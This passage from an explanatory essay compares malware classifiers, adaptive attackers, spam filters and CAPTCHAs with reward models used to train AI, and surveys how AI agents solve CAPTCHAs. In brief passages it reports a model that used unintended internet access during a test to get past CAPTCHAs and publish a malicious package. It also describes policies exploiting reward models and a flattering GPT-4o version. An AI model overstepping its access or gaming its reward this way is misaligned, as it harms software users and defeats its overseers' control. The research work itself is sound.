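Labelling a well-chosen 10% brought more than 90% of the improvement that came from labelling everything. This matters because an average company can label only about 80 files a day by hand, according to an estimate the researchers cite. But retraining didn't make either classifier reliable, and an extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Owners can also retrain only when they detect a change in the incoming files. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares this approach with retraining on a fixed schedule.

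Joyce and colleagues found much less decay over a shorter period. They trained a classifier on a year of files, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of harmless files. This is consistent with *TESSERACT*, since a classifier may stay accurate for three months and still fail over two years.

The same classifier did worse on malware designed or able to evade detection. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had initially missed. The classifier rated a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test, and 4.6% of the time when the malicious files were the initially missed ones. Its performance also fell on 75 malware families that weren't in the training data. This was partly because less than 1%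 of the files in that test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test, and the measure used falls when malware is rarer.

These labels also come from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detect it on a later scan, and harmless if none does. Malware that every product still misses is therefore labelled harmless, so the test would count a classifier's correct detection of it as a false positive.

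Retraining on new files doesn't necessarily protect against deliberate evasion either. In *REPLICANT* (2026), an unchanged classifier had an average F1 score of 26.7 out of 100 over time, and simulated attackers got past it at least 94% of the time. Retraining on new files raised the score to 49.8. A classifier trained on evasive files was very hard to fool, but after it was updated with ordinary new files alone, attackers succeeded about 20% of the time. When each update also included evasive files, attackers with full knowledge of the classifier succeeded 0.6% of the time, and the F1 score was still 49.0. Updating a classifier for one kind of change can evidently weaken its defence against another.

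### Is there a floor under detection?

Most studies of adaptive malware test it against a detector that never changes. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both sides and had them respond to each other on an isolated network. The attacking program changes its behaviour when it senses a defensive response. It completed its tasks without setting off any of four existing security systems running on the same machine.

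Luo's own detector learns what normal activity looks like from features such as which program ran, what started it and how much time had passed since the previous event. It also runs several other tests, including one for suspiciously regular timing. Four successive versions each flagged 93% or 94% of the attacker's events. After 20 minutes of calibration on a new machine, the latest version wrongly flagged 3.84% of normal events. Luo calls the 93% a "detection floor" that holds however the attacker adapts, because the detector has learned normal behaviour rather than particular attacks.

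Several of Luo's other results are evidence against such a floor. With only the model of normal behaviour switched on, the detector flagged 0.4% of the attacker's events. The timing test accounted for most of the detection, and a further experiment showed that an attacker could evade it without slowing down. Luo could still detect that attacker by counting small anomalies over a longer period, but says this might fail against an attacker that also imitated normal commands. In the experiment that switched off parts of the detector, the full system reached 93% but also flagged 24.7% of normal events.

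Luo also ran a contest in which defensive software found and terminated variants of the attacker, and the results guided the choice of new variants. When the defence used only a blacklist, it caught nothing, so no variant had an advantage. When it began to look for suspicious behaviour, it terminated all nine variants. By the fourth generation, one variant survived all three of its ten-minute runs, finished its tasks and went undetected through six patrols. The patrols relied mainly on timing, so the full detector might have done better.

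On public recordings of simulated break-ins at a network of Windows computers, the same method caught between 23% and 87% of attack events, depending on the computer. It did worst when the intruders behaved most like ordinary users. False positives rose from zero in the training period to between 5% and 24% about a week later.

The 93% is one detector's result against one family of attackers, both built by the same person. The finding that attackers adapt to whatever the defence actually penalises is easier to generalise, since Hotmail saw the same thing. Luo also argues that defenders have a lasting advantage, because they can train on stored data while attackers must experiment on live systems and risk discovery. This is less true of malware authors who can test their files on a public scanner first.

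### Which of these advantages does a reward model have?

Spam filters get their labels from the people spammers target. A message that slips through usually annoys its recipient, who may report it, so a successful campaign soon produces evidence that can be used to filter it. Large AI companies also get feedback from many users, but those users may like an answer that exploits a reward model. For example, users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, judging by their clicks. Malware falls in between, because victims don't want it but may not notice it.

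Email providers and antivirus companies can also use evidence that is hard to change, such as a domain's history or what a program does when it runs. A reward model normally receives only a prompt and an answer, and the policy can freely change any word of the answer. Executed tests and answer keys provide harder-to-change evidence for programming and maths. For advice or creative writing, the nearest equivalent is fresh human judgment, but that is slower, and a persuasive answer can influence it.

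Hotmail had to rebuild its filters while spammers kept sending, but a developer can pause the policy's training until the new reward model is ready. Between reward model updates, however, a policy learns from far more queries than a spammer could easily make. A training run with 500 steps and 1,000 answers per step would give it half a million scores. Each score is also an estimate of how good the answer is, while Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether a message had passed.

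Spam filters and reward models differ most in the consequences of their mistakes. Suppose both wrongly approve 1% of bad items. The filter's users see a little spam and delete it. But the policy trains on the reward model's mistakes, so it produces more answers of the same kind, as happened with the "Okay" replies in the experiments by Baldo and colleagues. A reward model therefore needs to be more reliable than a spam filter on the outputs where it is most likely to be wrong.

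Unlike email providers, developers can discard a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model and restart from an earlier version, as Wolf and colleagues did after each round.

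## CAPTCHAs

By 2003, spammers were using programs to register thousands of free email accounts every minute. Yahoo began showing new users a distorted word to type, which most people could do but programs of the time could not. This was an early CAPTCHA, a "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Unlike a spam filter, which has to classify whatever messages arrive, a CAPTCHA lets the website choose the test. Even so, programs now solve the most widely used puzzles, and websites increasingly rely on other evidence.

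### A test built on an unsolved problem

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) formally defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people pass. Any program that often passes must also solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. Nobody can prove that such a program is impossible, since the human brain already passes the tests. A CAPTCHA's security therefore depends on the shared belief that the problem is hard, much as some encryption depends on the belief that factoring large numbers is hard. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit either way, since websites can tell people from programs until someone breaks the test, and breaking it would mean AI has advanced.

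They also required the test's code to be public, with only its random choices kept secret. Otherwise a program could pass by learning a hidden list of answers, which would not advance AI.

An AI problem has no setting that strengthens it the way a longer key strengthens encryption. The nearest substitute is to ask several questions. If people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program 50%, a website can set ten puzzles and require eight correct answers. People then pass about 93% of the time and the program about 5%. As with text detectors that judge several passages together, halving the gap between the two success rates roughly quadruples the number of puzzles needed. More puzzles take longer to solve, and von Ahn and colleagues thought that tests which take people a long time were "probably useless" in practice.

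### From words to images to behaviour

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs had failed by 2014, when automated tools could read them with over 99% accuracy. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Google, which bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, later asked users to pick out objects such as traffic lights in a grid of street photographs. In 2014 Google released reCAPTCHA v2, which starts with a checkbox, looks at how the visitor behaves, and shows the image grid only if something seems suspicious. The article adds that researchers' programs were solving the grids about 70% of the time by 2016.

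Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) raised the success rate to 100% in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, meaning that their program always got through eventually, often after several image challenges. It needed about as many challenges as people did.

Breaking these tests advanced AI less than von Ahn and colleagues had hoped. Plesner and colleagues broke the CAPTCHA by adapting publicly available software, so their attack relied on general progress in AI rather than contributing to it. CAPTCHAs may have contributed in a different way, because websites have often used people's answers to label data. Those labels can help train the kind of program that the tests are meant to stop.

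### People and programs compared

In Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, 1,400 participants solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites use. This table sets their results beside the best published results for programs:

| Test | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: accuracy | Programs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
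| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | Under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCaptcha image puzzle | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 71–85% | 3–5 | 100% | 1.4 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for programs come from other papers, so people and programs didn't face the same puzzles. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured how often participants agreed with one another. Ignoring capitalization raised average agreement from 65% to 85%, so the table understates how well people read the words.

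People and programs were also closer on the image grids. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real-world use, found that people got 93% of the image challenges right, in an average of 10.4 seconds. That accuracy is higher than the 85% for programs, but the study predates the 100% result.

Whether AI outperforms people on a CAPTCHA can depend on small details of the puzzle. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), a small open model trained on the puzzles beat people on image grids (96% against 88%) and distorted words (98.5% against 84%). But it found inverted letters only 52% of the time, against 94% for people.

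### What general-purpose agents can do

Those programs were mostly specialists. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight general AI models that operate a web page by looking at it, clicking and dragging. These are the average success rates of the three best:

| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
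| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The first two columns cover ten kinds of puzzle, the third covers five and the last covers eight. For the last column, a correct answer counted only if the agent had reached it through a plausible series of actions. Claude Opus 4.6 often found the correct answer but failed this check. This suggests that the way a visitor solves a puzzle is now better evidence of whether they are human than a correct answer is.

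Newer models can struggle too. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had unintended access to the real internet and tried to open an account on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the model repeatedly going over the same images until the challenge expired. According to the Ukrainian news report *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026), CAPTCHAs took up hundreds of pages of the model's 1,022-page log. But the model eventually got through and published a malicious package. Schneier also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game that parodies CAPTCHAs with increasingly absurd tests.

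An attacker doesn't need the newest model, however. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used free models on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only 58% of one type of reCAPTCHA challenge and 43.5% of the other, but the system passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions. A session can include several challenges, so one failure doesn't have to end it. For example, a program that succeeds half the time and gets four tries will pass at least once in 94% of sessions.

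### Why harder puzzles stopped working

Unlike a spam filter, a CAPTCHA can't become much more complicated without its users noticing, because everyone who visits the website has to take the test. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, people's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6% and they took longer. In a follow-up study, 30% of participants gave up before the end, even though they were being paid.

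Asking more questions has the same drawback. At the 2023 success rates for image grids, 93% for people and 85% for programs, a website would have to set about 160 puzzles to admit 95% of people and only 5% of programs, which would take each visitor 27 minutes. Once programs do better than people, asking more questions increases the programs' advantage. If people solve 81% of puzzles and programs solve 85%, a pass mark of eight out of ten admits 71% of people and 82% of programs.

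Plesner and colleagues point out that a CAPTCHA should never lock anyone out, so practically everyone above a certain age, not just the average person, has to be able to pass it, whatever their language or background. Many puzzles already exclude people with visual disabilities, and programs can also solve the audio versions meant to help them. A CAPTCHA therefore has to be easy enough for the least able user but too hard for the best program, which gets more difficult to achieve as programs improve and users stay much the same.

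A CAPTCHA has to generate new puzzles automatically, along with the answers it needs to grade responses. If its code is public, as von Ahn and colleagues required in their original definition, anyone can use it to produce unlimited labelled examples and train a program on them. Keeping the code secret only slows this down, since people can label puzzles too. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) concludes that AI will inevitably learn any task that people can label at scale.

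Changing a CAPTCHA's pictures but not its task doesn't seem to help for long. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) simulated a year in which the operator altered the images every month to confuse a fast image classifier. The alterations could cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to zero, but it recovered every time because the attacker had an outside source of new labels, a slower general model that could still recognise most of the images.

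### Signals outside the puzzle

Like email providers, the companies that run CAPTCHAs began using evidence that is harder to change than an answer. Plesner and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v2 relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history. When their program made all its attempts from one internet address, reCAPTCHA also detected the repetition and sharply increased the number of challenges after 20 runs. The researchers stopped the experiment after about 200 more runs.

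Newer systems often show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably a person) based on how they use the site. Others, such as Cloudflare's Turnstile, also check whether an IP address has sent many automated requests and whether the visit comes from a genuine device. The device check, called device attestation, uses a digital signature produced by hardware or software on the phone or computer.

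Some of these signals are likely to last longer than others. Programs can learn to imitate behaviour, just as they learned to read distorted words. Ng Chong, a technology director at the United Nations University, told Live Science that a tool he had built sometimes got past reCAPTCHA v2 without triggering the image grid. A signature is much harder to forge, but it only shows that a real device is present, and someone can connect a program to a real phone.

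Proof of personhood is meant to close that gap. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, for example by examining an identity document, and gives them a credential. The holder can then show websites that they are a person, ideally without revealing which one. People could still lend or sell their credentials, but a website could limit each credential to a few accounts, so an attacker who wanted thousands of accounts would need many people to cooperate. However, everyone has to trust the issuer, and anyone who can't get a credential is shut out.

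Judging visitors by their history also has drawbacks. *Dazed & Confused* argues that reCAPTCHA v2 mainly serves to collect tracking data and free image labels under the pretext of security. Someone with a new computer or strict privacy settings may also look suspicious. Websites that don't want to lose such visitors often fall back on the image grid, so bots can still get in by solving the old puzzle, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the weakest link in the system.

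Websites mostly want to stop abuse, and being a program is becoming a less reliable sign of abuse. A shop may welcome an AI agent that buys something for its owner, while a person paid to write fake reviews would pass any test for being human.

### Do CAPTCHAs still raise the cost of abuse?

The best argument for CAPTCHAs is that they can deter abuse even if software can beat them. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes their premise as economic, in that the task should be easy for a person but expensive for software. As with spam, a small cost per attempt can be enough to make abuse unprofitable.

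But that cost is limited by the price of hiring a person to solve the puzzle. CAPTCHA farms pay workers to solve puzzles for bots. If a worker earns $2 an hour (an invented wage) and takes 15 seconds per puzzle, each one costs less than a cent. Even a puzzle that no program could solve would add only about a cent to the price of a fake account. That may stop someone from posting millions of junk comments, but it won't stop anyone who makes a dollar from each account. With free models, passing reCAPTCHA now costs much less than even the price of hiring a person.

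Researchers are looking for tasks that would restore the gap between people and machines. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its modern puzzles and that every AI agent fell far short. Nine months later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reported that this barrier had collapsed and that leading models solved older logic puzzles 80% to 100% of the time.

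Liu and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of puzzle, involving things like mirrors, moving shapes and jigsaws. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. More time to reason helped only a little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Part of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set. Some of the failures look easy to fix. In one jigsaw, the agent pressed "Submit" without trying to drag a piece. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 60% of one type of jigsaw, though that figure apparently comes from only five attempts.

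Attacking these puzzles would be less expensive than Liu and colleagues argue. They call it ruinously expensive because testing GPT-5.2 cost over $3,100, but a sensible attacker would use a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for the whole test and solved about 17 of 519 puzzles, or roughly 40 cents per solved puzzle. At the same hypothetical wage, a person would cost less than 2 cents per solved puzzle. For now, the new puzzles make hiring people cheaper than using a model, which is about the most a puzzle can do.

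That may not last, since GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and newer models may do better. The puzzles would also be easy to train on, because the generator that makes them supplies the answers. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, notes that CAPTCHAs based on reasoning have so far been used only in laboratory or other outside tests. Attackers have therefore had little reason to train a program on them.
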